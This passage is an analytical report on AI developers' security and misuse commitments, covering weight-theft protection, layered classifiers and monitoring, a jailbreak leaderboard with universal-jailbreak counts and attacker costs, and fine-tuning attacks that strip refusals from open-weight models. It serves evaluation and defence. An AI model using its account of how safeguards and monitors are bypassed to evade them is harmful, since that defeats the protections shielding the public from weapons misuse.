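The ASL-3 security standard is the most relevant promise to examine because Anthropic says it has met the standard. It is supposed to make the company highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's. Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

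The May 2025 change concerned which insiders count as "sophisticated", a risk the standard doesn't cover. Under the amended footnote, this group includes employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Employees who can't get into those systems are a "basic" risk, which the standard does cover. Anthropic also excluded insiders working for a state.

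The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on a person's access, not their skill. An ordinary engineer who is allowed to request access for an afternoon counts as a sophisticated insider.

AI Lab Watch says the exception probably covers many employees. It argues that a company vulnerable to many of its employees is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account or computer gains that employee's access. RAND similarly says that reducing insider risk also helps against attackers who pose as insiders. AI Lab Watch presumed that Anthropic added the exception because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the earlier wording.

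Karnofsky's account from inside the company makes that presumption more plausible. Some people at Anthropic believed the aim was to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others believed the aim was a lower standard that didn't cover such employees. He considers this standard not very ambitious, and thinks Anthropic probably met it and would have done so even without the limits on outgoing data that took so much of its effort.

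A company shouldn't be able to spend months on a major security project without agreeing on whether it covers the people with the most access. Even with better resources, the company might not have met the more demanding version in time, but with a clearer standard it would have known this earlier.

The amended ASL-3 standard requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the matching numbers. Both aim mainly at attackers weaker than a determined state. But RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop, and calls reducing insider risk a key goal of the level. The amended ASL-3 standard does not cover the employees best placed to take the weights.

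How much the exception weakens protection depends on how many people can request access. If Anthropic has reduced that number to a few dozen carefully vetted staff, the exception may be tolerable. If hundreds of researchers can ask, AI Lab Watch is right that many outside attackers could get in through one of them.

### What level developers have reached

No independent body appears to have published a rating of a named developer on RAND's scale. The available estimates cover the industry as a whole. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier AI companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, which would mean they are prepared for organized criminals but not for more capable attackers.

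This may be somewhat generous. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, the speaker said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice to decline. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for weights to be only on servers, and a company must meet SL2 before it can reach SL3. The practice may have ended since the talk, but it is doubtful that a company still doing this meets even SL2, whatever it has spent on more advanced protection.

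An industry-wide average also isn't very useful, because it would hide the security improvements Anthropic made during 2026 and how far the weakest company lagged behind.

Part of the problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a developer's security. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers must either treat their AI facilities like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls, with no proven basis for assessing them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still an initial public draft in July. RAND's security levels provide a shared vocabulary, but RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

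Outsiders also lack access to companies' internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even in the best outside assessments of AI, no independent auditors draw extensively on non-public information. AI Lab Watch thinks a company couldn't demonstrate its level of security even if it wanted to, which gives its competitors reason to suspect it is cutting corners.

For now, a rater judging whether a developer can reach SL4 has to start from an uncertain estimate of the developer's current security level, so any forecast will be very rough. This uncertainty matters less when judging a promise of SL5, because even the optimistic estimate of SL3 leaves a developer two difficult levels short.

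### Whether the protection would arrive in time

Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Developers have given several dates for that capability, or something near it, which can be compared with the task force's target.

If "2028 or 2029" means that the option becomes available between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, and turning it on takes the full six months, SL5 would start running between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The table counts the months from each developer's date to the start and end of that range.

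| What the developer expects or claims | Date | Months until mid-2028 | Months until mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tells investors it has met its threshold for faster AI progress | November 2026 | 19 | 43 |
| Earliest time Anthropic considers plausible for AI that automates the work of top research teams | Early 2027 (counted from the end of March) | 15 | 39 |
| End of the two years in which Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching its higher thresholds | February 2028 | 4 | 28 |
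| OpenAI's goal for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 3 | 27 |

SL5 comes too late in every row. The smallest gap is three months, which assumes that the task force succeeds at the earliest date and that OpenAI succeeds no sooner than it plans. The first row deserves less weight than the others because Anthropic had judged its newest model to be below that threshold.

The dates are also different kinds of claims. OpenAI's date is a goal. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that the capabilities would arrive at some point within two years, so February 2028 is the end of a window and the gap could be much longer. The task force's date is an ambition that no developer has promised to meet, and it covers only the ability to switch SL5 on.

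Companies might also be too optimistic about how quickly their own research will progress. If OpenAI's automated researcher arrived in mid-2030, more than two years late, even the slow version of the SL5 schedule would finish in time. AI could also shorten the security work by writing and checking software. It would probably help less with buildings, chip designs and background checks, and AI Lab Watch suggested that companies start with the work that AI won't speed up much. AI Lab Watch also reported an impression, based on conversations with security specialists, that completing the whole process in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

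A developer might not need SL5 when it automates AI research. Anthropic recommends only security near SL4 for that stage. That should be easier to reach, but none of the three companies' frameworks includes a date for reaching it, and Anthropic doesn't say which RAND level its July 2027 security goal would achieve.

Even when a company has the option to turn on SL5, it will have to decide early. If it waits until a model crosses the threshold, the model could spend up to six months with weaker protection. To avoid this, the company would have to act on a forecast and accept slower research before it was sure the danger was real.

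A developer that won't accept those months of exposure can hold the model back instead. The shortest wait, three months, would be about twice as long as the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in 2026. The longest would be OpenAI's, at 27 months.

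## Whether misuse can be reliably blocked on hosted models

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can usually open an account and ask it for help, without having to steal it. A hosted model runs only on servers the developer controls, so every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer therefore has several chances to stop a dangerous exchange, and it can repair a safeguard after someone breaks it. It can't do either for a copy that someone else runs from stolen weights.

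### Which attackers developers promise to stop

Anthropic's current policy sets different standards for different attackers. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking." For models that could help make new weapons, it wants protection good enough that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models." Its example of such an attacker is a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top universities. Once models can automate AI research, the standard extends to users backed by the most capable states.

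Those are recommendations to the industry. Anthropic's own promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections includes keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it deployed in May 2025.

The word "reliably" makes these standards easier to meet than they may sound. Making a weapon involves many questions, so an attacker needs a method that works repeatedly. A developer can let an occasional dangerous answer through and still meet the standards, provided nobody can get such answers consistently or for long.

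OpenAI's wording is vaguer. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models at the High level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. Models at the Critical level also need them during development. This wording doesn't specify an attacker or a success rate, so a rater has to find out what OpenAI counts as sufficient before judging whether the company can achieve it.

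### How the layers work

As a first layer of protection, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to give their rules priority over a user's instructions. If a model has no other layer, an attacker only has to get past this training.

Developers therefore add one classifier that scores the user's request and another that scores the answer while the model is still writing it. In the design Anthropic published in October 2024, the second classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through and deliver harmless answers with little delay.

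Real-time classifiers have to be fast and use little computing power, so Anthropic also planned a slower check. A small model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable model, which could use more because no customer would be waiting for it. This check would come too late to block an answer, but it could alert the company to a dangerous user or a new jailbreak.

The company can then ban the user. Bans matter most against people who are still looking for a jailbreak, since they may need hundreds of attempts and the company could detect any one of them.

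Finally, the company repairs the weakness. Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers on each new jailbreak and test them before relying on them again. If the repair took too long, the company could change the model's standing instructions in the meantime. Staff would decide the cases that needed human judgment.

Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the same way of disguising a request works against all three, one in ten does. A developer that lists many safeguards in its framework may therefore have much less protection than the list suggests.

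### How Anthropic met its ASL-3 promise

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required it to implement the ASL-3 safeguards before deploying a model that had crossed the relevant threshold. The company activated them that month, about seven months after publishing its plans. Anthropic later concluded that the standard "did prove feasible" and that it had met the standard alone, with a reasonable burden on its operations. thezvi, who criticizes the company at length for abandoning other commitments, agrees that it successfully implemented these safeguards.

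The classifiers were a research achievement, but Karnofsky attributes much of the difficulty to work done elsewhere in the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and rework them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decide which customers should get exemptions. Anthropic also had to make sure that partners offering its models on their own platforms ran the same classifiers.

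These people often disagreed about what was dangerous, so the executive responsible for the policy met regularly with different departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky credits the policy with this cooperation, though he is unsure the goal deserved so much effort.

A rater who looks only at a developer's research team could therefore be too optimistic, because a company might build excellent classifiers but be unable to run them everywhere its models run. Anthropic partly failed in this way. The contractor traffic went unfiltered for 11 months starting in May 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3, so its classifiers could not have blocked any misuse there.

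Karnofsky describes a habit at Anthropic that helps keep the safeguards from eroding. The company wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposes an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain it in the next update. This makes it harder to make a bad decision quietly, though it doesn't rule one out.

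Anthropic's claim that it met the standard is a self-assessment. Outsiders can check part of that claim by trying to break the safeguards through an ordinary account, without seeing internal documents.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

The best public comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in June and July 2026.

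They wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests were technical, and outside specialists reviewed them to confirm that they had little legitimate use. The other half were less technical and had an obviously harmful purpose.

The team then assembled 1,500 possible jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) chose the other 500.

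Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on all 72 requests in that field. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one by random search |
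|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The team also found none for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck with a single release.

The average costs are the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and must be confident it works, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests candidates one at a time and checks the promising ones on about 100 requests. Such an attacker would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok, depending on the field, or between $307 and $581 on Gemini. Both ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any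 of the four models.

The exception for biology is important because developers have worked especially hard on that risk. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, though the red-teamer's choices had included ten jailbreaks that worked in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3. The technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in just one field, but FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the impression that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every field.

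The automated scoring may explain some of the zeros in biology. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the scoring had missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably weren't spread that evenly, since ten jailbreaks did meet the threshold on Grok 4.3. Still, the test is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cyber, where the scoring missed about 11% of successful jailbreaks.

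This problem casts less doubt on the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The human reviewers also checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking disputed cases, found no successful jailbreaks.

### What finding no jailbreak can prove

A random search can find no jailbreaks even when many exist. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate at least 300,000 working jailbreaks could exist.

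The red-teamer's results make it unlikely that as many as three in 1,000 random combinations work against Claude. Against Grok and Gemini, the red-teamer's choices were more than ten times as likely to succeed as random ones. If the red-teamer had the same advantage against Claude, and three in 1,000 random combinations worked, at least one of the 500 choices would almost certainly have succeeded. But expertise gained on weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, and many of the 500 choices resembled one another.

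Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it in a given field. This figure is best understood as a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. It also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

The estimate covers only fixed attacks. The team left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's responses, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. The team acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, so Claude and GPT might well have done worse against them.

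In another respect, the test was too easy on the attacker, because its cost formula counts the price and number of queries but not the accounts an attacker would lose to bans. The score therefore measures refusal training and real-time filters, but very little of monitoring, account action or repair. A developer that bans people quickly may be harder to attack than its score suggests.

The team also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped someone cause harm. That matters little when comparing 385 jailbreaks with none, but it means the results can't show how much danger a weak safeguard creates.

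Even with these limits, the leaderboard is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI can stop individuals who combine known methods and have a few hundred dollars to spend. That is close to what Anthropic promises for individuals and small teams, though a patient, expert team could try methods that FAR.AI left out. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had not reached that level by July 2026, except perhaps in biology.

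### What other tests found

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although dedicated engineering had made this much harder. Davies leads the institute's work on universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

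Davies gave his talk about a year before FAR.AI's test, when these safeguards were newer, so developers may have closed some of the gap since then. But both results could be true of the same model, because a skilled team with time to study one target can find weaknesses that a broad search through known methods misses. Developers therefore should not promise in their frameworks that nobody will ever break a safeguard. They can more realistically promise to make jailbreaks difficult to find and to ensure that they stop working soon after someone uses them.

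Developers rank in a fairly consistent order across tests, but the gaps between them vary. *aiXamine* (2026) reports scores out of 100 for older models: 98 for Claude 4.5, 90 for GPT-5, 78 for Grok 4.1 and 70 for Gemini 3. The gaps were much larger for the one attack that adapts to the model's answers, where Claude scored 96, GPT-5 75, Grok 38 and Gemini 20.

On the same test, two open-weight Qwen models scored 99, ahead of every hosted model. A rater should be careful with a result like that, because a model can do well on a fixed set of attacks without having the filters and monitoring that a hosted service can add. (Safeguards on downloadable models also face the separate problem that users can remove them.)

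In the security vendor F5's rankings, *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, as in FAR.AI's test. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards considerably within a few months, or Grok 4.7 may only do well on F5's attacks. FAR.AI's much larger test would be a better way to find out.

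### Whether the weaker developers could catch up

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that developers can close the gap with methods they already know about, so weak security is a choice rather than a technical limit. Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defenses against those attacks in their products.

Timm and colleagues recommend several of these defenses. Developers can filter requests and answers separately, train models to put safety rules above a user's instructions, and test combinations of attacks as well as single ones. They can also monitor a model's reasoning before it answers, or look for warning signs in its internal activity. The last two are especially useful because an attacker who disguises the visible text may not be able to disguise the model's reasoning or internal activity.

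Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and co-wrote the report, has become more hopeful. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he has worked on resisting attacks on AI for a decade and until recently was fairly pessimistic about finding effective defenses against people who want to use AI to cause as much harm as possible. His earlier pessimism gives his new view some weight.

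Even if the gap is fixable, closing it could take a long time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A developer that started in July 2026 and needed as long would not finish before the second half of 2027. It could save time by copying published methods, but it would still have to do the kind of company-wide work that Karnofsky describes.

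SpaceXAI's progress between two releases suggests that priorities also matter. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses that the red-teamer had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many weaknesses as before, or more, in the other four fields. Developers as large as SpaceXAI and Google can hardly argue that they lack the resources for the remaining safeguards. A much smaller company could make that argument more plausibly, though it could perhaps buy filtering from another company.

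Raters can now treat protection against amateurs as a requirement that other developers have already met. A developer that hasn't yet met it can therefore promise it more credibly, provided it allows enough time, but also has less excuse for lacking the safeguard.

Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so one company's success at blocking misuse protects the public less than it protects that company's reputation. Someone who fails with Claude can try Grok for little money. How much this matters depends on whether the less protected model is capable enough to help, which the leaderboard didn't measure. Still, Anthropic can fully keep its promise about its own products while the overall risk hardly changes.

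### Restricting access when the safeguards aren't good enough

A developer that can't safeguard a capability well enough to offer it to everyone can offer it to fewer people. Nearly any developer can do this, because it requires no new science, only staff to check applicants and a willingness to lose some sales.

Anthropic made access controls one of the four layers in its 2024 plan. It would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the proposed work before loosening the standard safeguards for that partner. The vetting is supposed to make up for the weaker filters. This lets a company keep strict filters for the public without blocking legitimate biologists' work, but each exemption also gives attackers a reason to steal that partner's account.

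OpenAI restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level, it planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations evaluate those abilities before release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it would also give outside testers guidance and security measures for handling the riskier abilities. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

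Limiting a model to a small group of testers is a particular problem for cybersecurity, because it excludes most of the people who defend computer systems and need to find security holes before attackers do. A company under pressure to help them will want to expand the group, but carefully vetting 50,000 people is much harder than vetting 50.

The restriction may also protect less than it appears to. If the public gets the same underlying model with its cyber abilities blocked, a jailbreak could give an outsider much of what the testers have. The restriction would then depend on the same filters whose weakness led the company to restrict access. A company can avoid this by training a less capable public model or by not releasing the model at all, as OpenAI has done so far with GPT-6.1 Astra.

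OpenAI acknowledges that it relies mostly on isolating and monitoring a model during training, and that the model's own behavior and the controls built into the service become more important as access widens. Restricting access can therefore give a developer time to improve those controls, but the developer will need them to sell the capability widely.

This makes restricted access a useful fallback. A developer that isn't sure its promised strong misuse safeguards will be ready could promise to limit the capability to a vetted group until they are. The second promise is much easier to keep, and a rater can check it by asking how many people have access and how the company chose them.

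### Well-funded teams and states

Nobody has publicly shown that a hosted model can resist the stronger attackers in Anthropic's recommendations. The $14,200 limit is useful for judging protection against an amateur, but it is less than 1.5% of $1 million, and Anthropic has in mind a program with several million dollars. Such a program could also pay specialists to develop new methods, including the adaptive ones FAR.AI left out.

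A state could also keep a large team working on one model for months, open many accounts under false names, and steal the login of a customer who already has an exemption. Developers could still make such attacks slow and risky, especially if they share information about suspicious accounts. But the UK institute's results suggest that a capable team with enough time will usually get past the safeguards.

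Anthropic says it recognized from the start that high robustness against misuse by states would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It hoped governments would be helping by the time models became capable enough to require such robustness. The company has since stopped promising to meet this standard and now lists it as a recommendation.

Anthropic's automated jailbreak-finding system, finished in October 2026, is the clearest sign of progress. When Anthropic set the goal, it hoped that such a system could eventually keep the company ahead of large teams of attackers working for a state. So far it has compared the system only with participants in its bug bounties, who may be very skilled but have less time and money than a state team would. After the system finds a jailbreak, Anthropic still has to fix it without blocking too many harmless requests.

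Stronger protection may be needed soon. In November, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold at which it recommends resistance to users backed by top-tier states. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report citing the Financial Times, says the company has activated part of its policy. Anthropic's plan for that stage calls for better ways to find jailbreaks, which it now has, but doesn't commit it to stopping a state from misusing its models.

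## Which safeguards survive the release of model weights

On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of a model it had previously kept private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), two of Apple's high-end desktop computers together can run it. Someone with that equipment can use the model without sending requests to Meta.

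Meta's classifiers, monitoring and bans don't reach someone who runs a private copy of the model. Several cloud companies also offer the model and can filter traffic on their own servers, but a user blocked by those filters can switch to a private copy.

Meta also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can fix a weakness in its next release, but anyone with the old version can keep using it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank CFG, notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release.

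Weight security no longer protects anything after release. It still matters beforehand, because a developer can no longer choose to withhold a model once someone has stolen the weights. But a promise of strong weight security adds very little if the developer intends to publish the same model a few months later.

Refusal training survives the download because it changes the weights themselves, but users can remove it by training the model further. OpenAI tested this on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. Only one person has to do this work, because others can download the result, and people have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models. Refusal training therefore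 mostly stops users who don't look for such a version.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Since about 2024, researchers have tried to build refusals that survive harmful retraining. One well-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates such retraining during training, measures how harmful the model would become, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. A later method, SEAM, aims to make harmful retraining backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that both methods fail against simple attacks.

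Such methods have tended to perform much better in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers attacked the defenses, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues built a common test to make such claims comparable. They subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defenses, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They set that limit because a model that answers every request but has lost its skills isn't much use to an attacker.

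Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean more compliant, specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. TAR was among the five defenses. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Muse Spark Open's total, so the result may not carry over exactly to the largest models. Still, a developer that promises lasting refusals in an open-weight model is promising something nobody has convincingly demonstrated.

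### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model has learned dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. A keyword search first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a list, which covers more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, roughly 8–9% of documents. Filtering with both stages used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

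The team then trained the filtered models on text about the topics that had been removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defenses that developers add after training. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. Training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit-breaking, another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics.

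This is the most encouraging result for open-weight models, but an attacker can still supply the missing information. The filtered models could use dangerous material given to them, for example through a search tool. Circuit-breaking made that harder, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little when the material is easy to find by searching, because a person could read it without the model's help.

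The attacks were also cheap. Each took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $340 even at $10 per processor-hour. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, nearly 3,000 times as much. Retraining a larger model costs more, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a serious group could go well beyond 10,000 steps. And the result comes from the team that built the filter, which is the kind of result that has often shrunk when outsiders tried the attack. (The team published its models, so outsiders can.)

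Filtering probably has to be thorough to work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology, so the halving had no substantial effect.

Filtering also seems less likely to work for cyberattacks, because finding a security hole to exploit it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to fix it. A developer that removed this knowledge would probably end up with a worse programming model, which would be a drawback for Muse Spark Open because Meta built it largely for coding.

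Timing also limits this safeguard, because a developer has to filter the data before training begins. If tests show that the finished model is dangerous, the developer can apply this safeguard only by training a new model on filtered data. A rater should therefore treat a promise to filter training data as feasible, but only if the developer makes it before training, and shouldn't assume that filtering alone will make a frontier model safe to release.

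### Testing the worst version before release

Users can modify an open-weight model, so a developer learns little about its risks by testing only the version it plans to publish. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the company's High capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

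Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend $1 million to $10 million on computing but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further on biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's methods.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model it had placed below its High capability threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on examples made for that purpose. It averaged about the same as o3 on four more tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

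A promise to run such a test before every release is feasible, at least for a company like OpenAI, which has already run one. A smaller company may be unable to imitate an attacker who is better at training models, so its test could underestimate the worst case. It could hire outside specialists or ask a government institute to help, which would count in its favor under the rubric's competence indicator.

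The harder problem is that released weights remain available as attack methods improve. OpenAI estimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss using the methods of August 2025, but someone who downloaded the model then can apply better methods to it in 2028. A developer could allow for this by releasing only models that stay well below the threshold in the worst-case test, and a rater could ask how large that margin is.

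### Withholding weights and releasing in stages

An open-weight developer can always keep a promise to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. If it hosts the model instead of releasing the weights, it can still use filters, monitoring and user bans.

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Meta did something like this in 2026. It launched the first Muse Spark in April without publishing the weights. In September, it still planned to publish version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The open-weight model it released in October was version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

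Delaying the release of a model's weights gives outsiders time to test the model and gives the developer time to see how people misuse it. CFG's *Beyond the binary* recommends a tiered approach, in which a model becomes more open only after rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. However, people who use a hosted model face its filters and the risk of a ban, so their behavior is an imperfect guide to what others will try with an unrestricted copy. The developer can stop at any stage before it releases the weights, but it can't withdraw them afterward.

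### What Meta promises

The April version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has detailed rules for releasing weights. It covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a significantly more rigorous update of the company's original framework.

Meta rates each model as Critical, High, or "moderate or lower". A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta promises to deploy such a model only after adding safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower and checking that they work.

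If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will first train the model further in the dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It will also assess how well the safeguards hold up against adversaries who can retrain the model. OpenAI ran similar tests on gpt-oss.

Together, these rules probably prevent Meta from publishing the weights of any High model. An adversary who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, so refusals can't bring the risk down to moderate. Filtering the training data might do so for some biological risks, but Meta would have needed to do it before training.

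Other parts of the framework suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. As an example of what it would accept from a model above the moderate level, Meta says the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of requests that could help with biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under each of a typical set of attacks. Even on a hosted model, an attack could then succeed on up to 60% of requests. If the attacks included retraining, an open-weight model would probably fall far below 40%. Meta says it may raise the standard where the type of deployment increases the risk.

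Meta also says that a model past one of its operational thresholds would need safeguards "throughout the model lifecycle". It can't keep that promise for weights it has published, because it can't control what happens to them after release.

### Whether Meta's 2026 releases followed the framework

Meta's first open release under the new framework was Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model published in August. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates it moderate or lower in all three fields but marks the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control as "inferred".

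Inferring a small model's ratings from tests of a related model can be reasonable. If Meta had retrained a stronger relative to be as dangerous as possible and found it safe enough, it would hardly need to repeat the exercise on the small one. But a rating for a hosted relative wouldn't justify the same conclusion. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, for example, rates another model moderate or lower "when deployed within Meta AI", partly because of safeguards carried over from Muse Spark, and a downloaded model doesn't run within Meta AI. To judge the Glimmer ratings, a rater would need to know which tests Meta inferred them from.

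Muse Spark Open is a harder case because it is far more capable. Mint reports Meta as saying that the model received extra safety training because users can modify it, and that it met release criteria based on the company's "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April document has a different title, so Meta may have changed the rules as well as the name.

The extra safety training offers little protection against someone who intends to remove it, so the worst-case test matters much more. In April, Meta promised to update a model's preparedness report promptly when the model moves from closed deployment to open release. A rater should check that report for details of the retraining, the results and the margin below High, because a statement that the model passed doesn't provide any of these.

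PyTorch describes software that lets users train Muse Spark Open further, which is one of the main attractions of an open model. The same software makes Meta's assumption about adversaries who retrain models very realistic.

*Beyond the Binary* found that safety varies significantly across companies and countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for releasing weights. A rater comparing Meta with Nvidia, Mistral or a Chinese developer therefore has to judge each company's promises separately.

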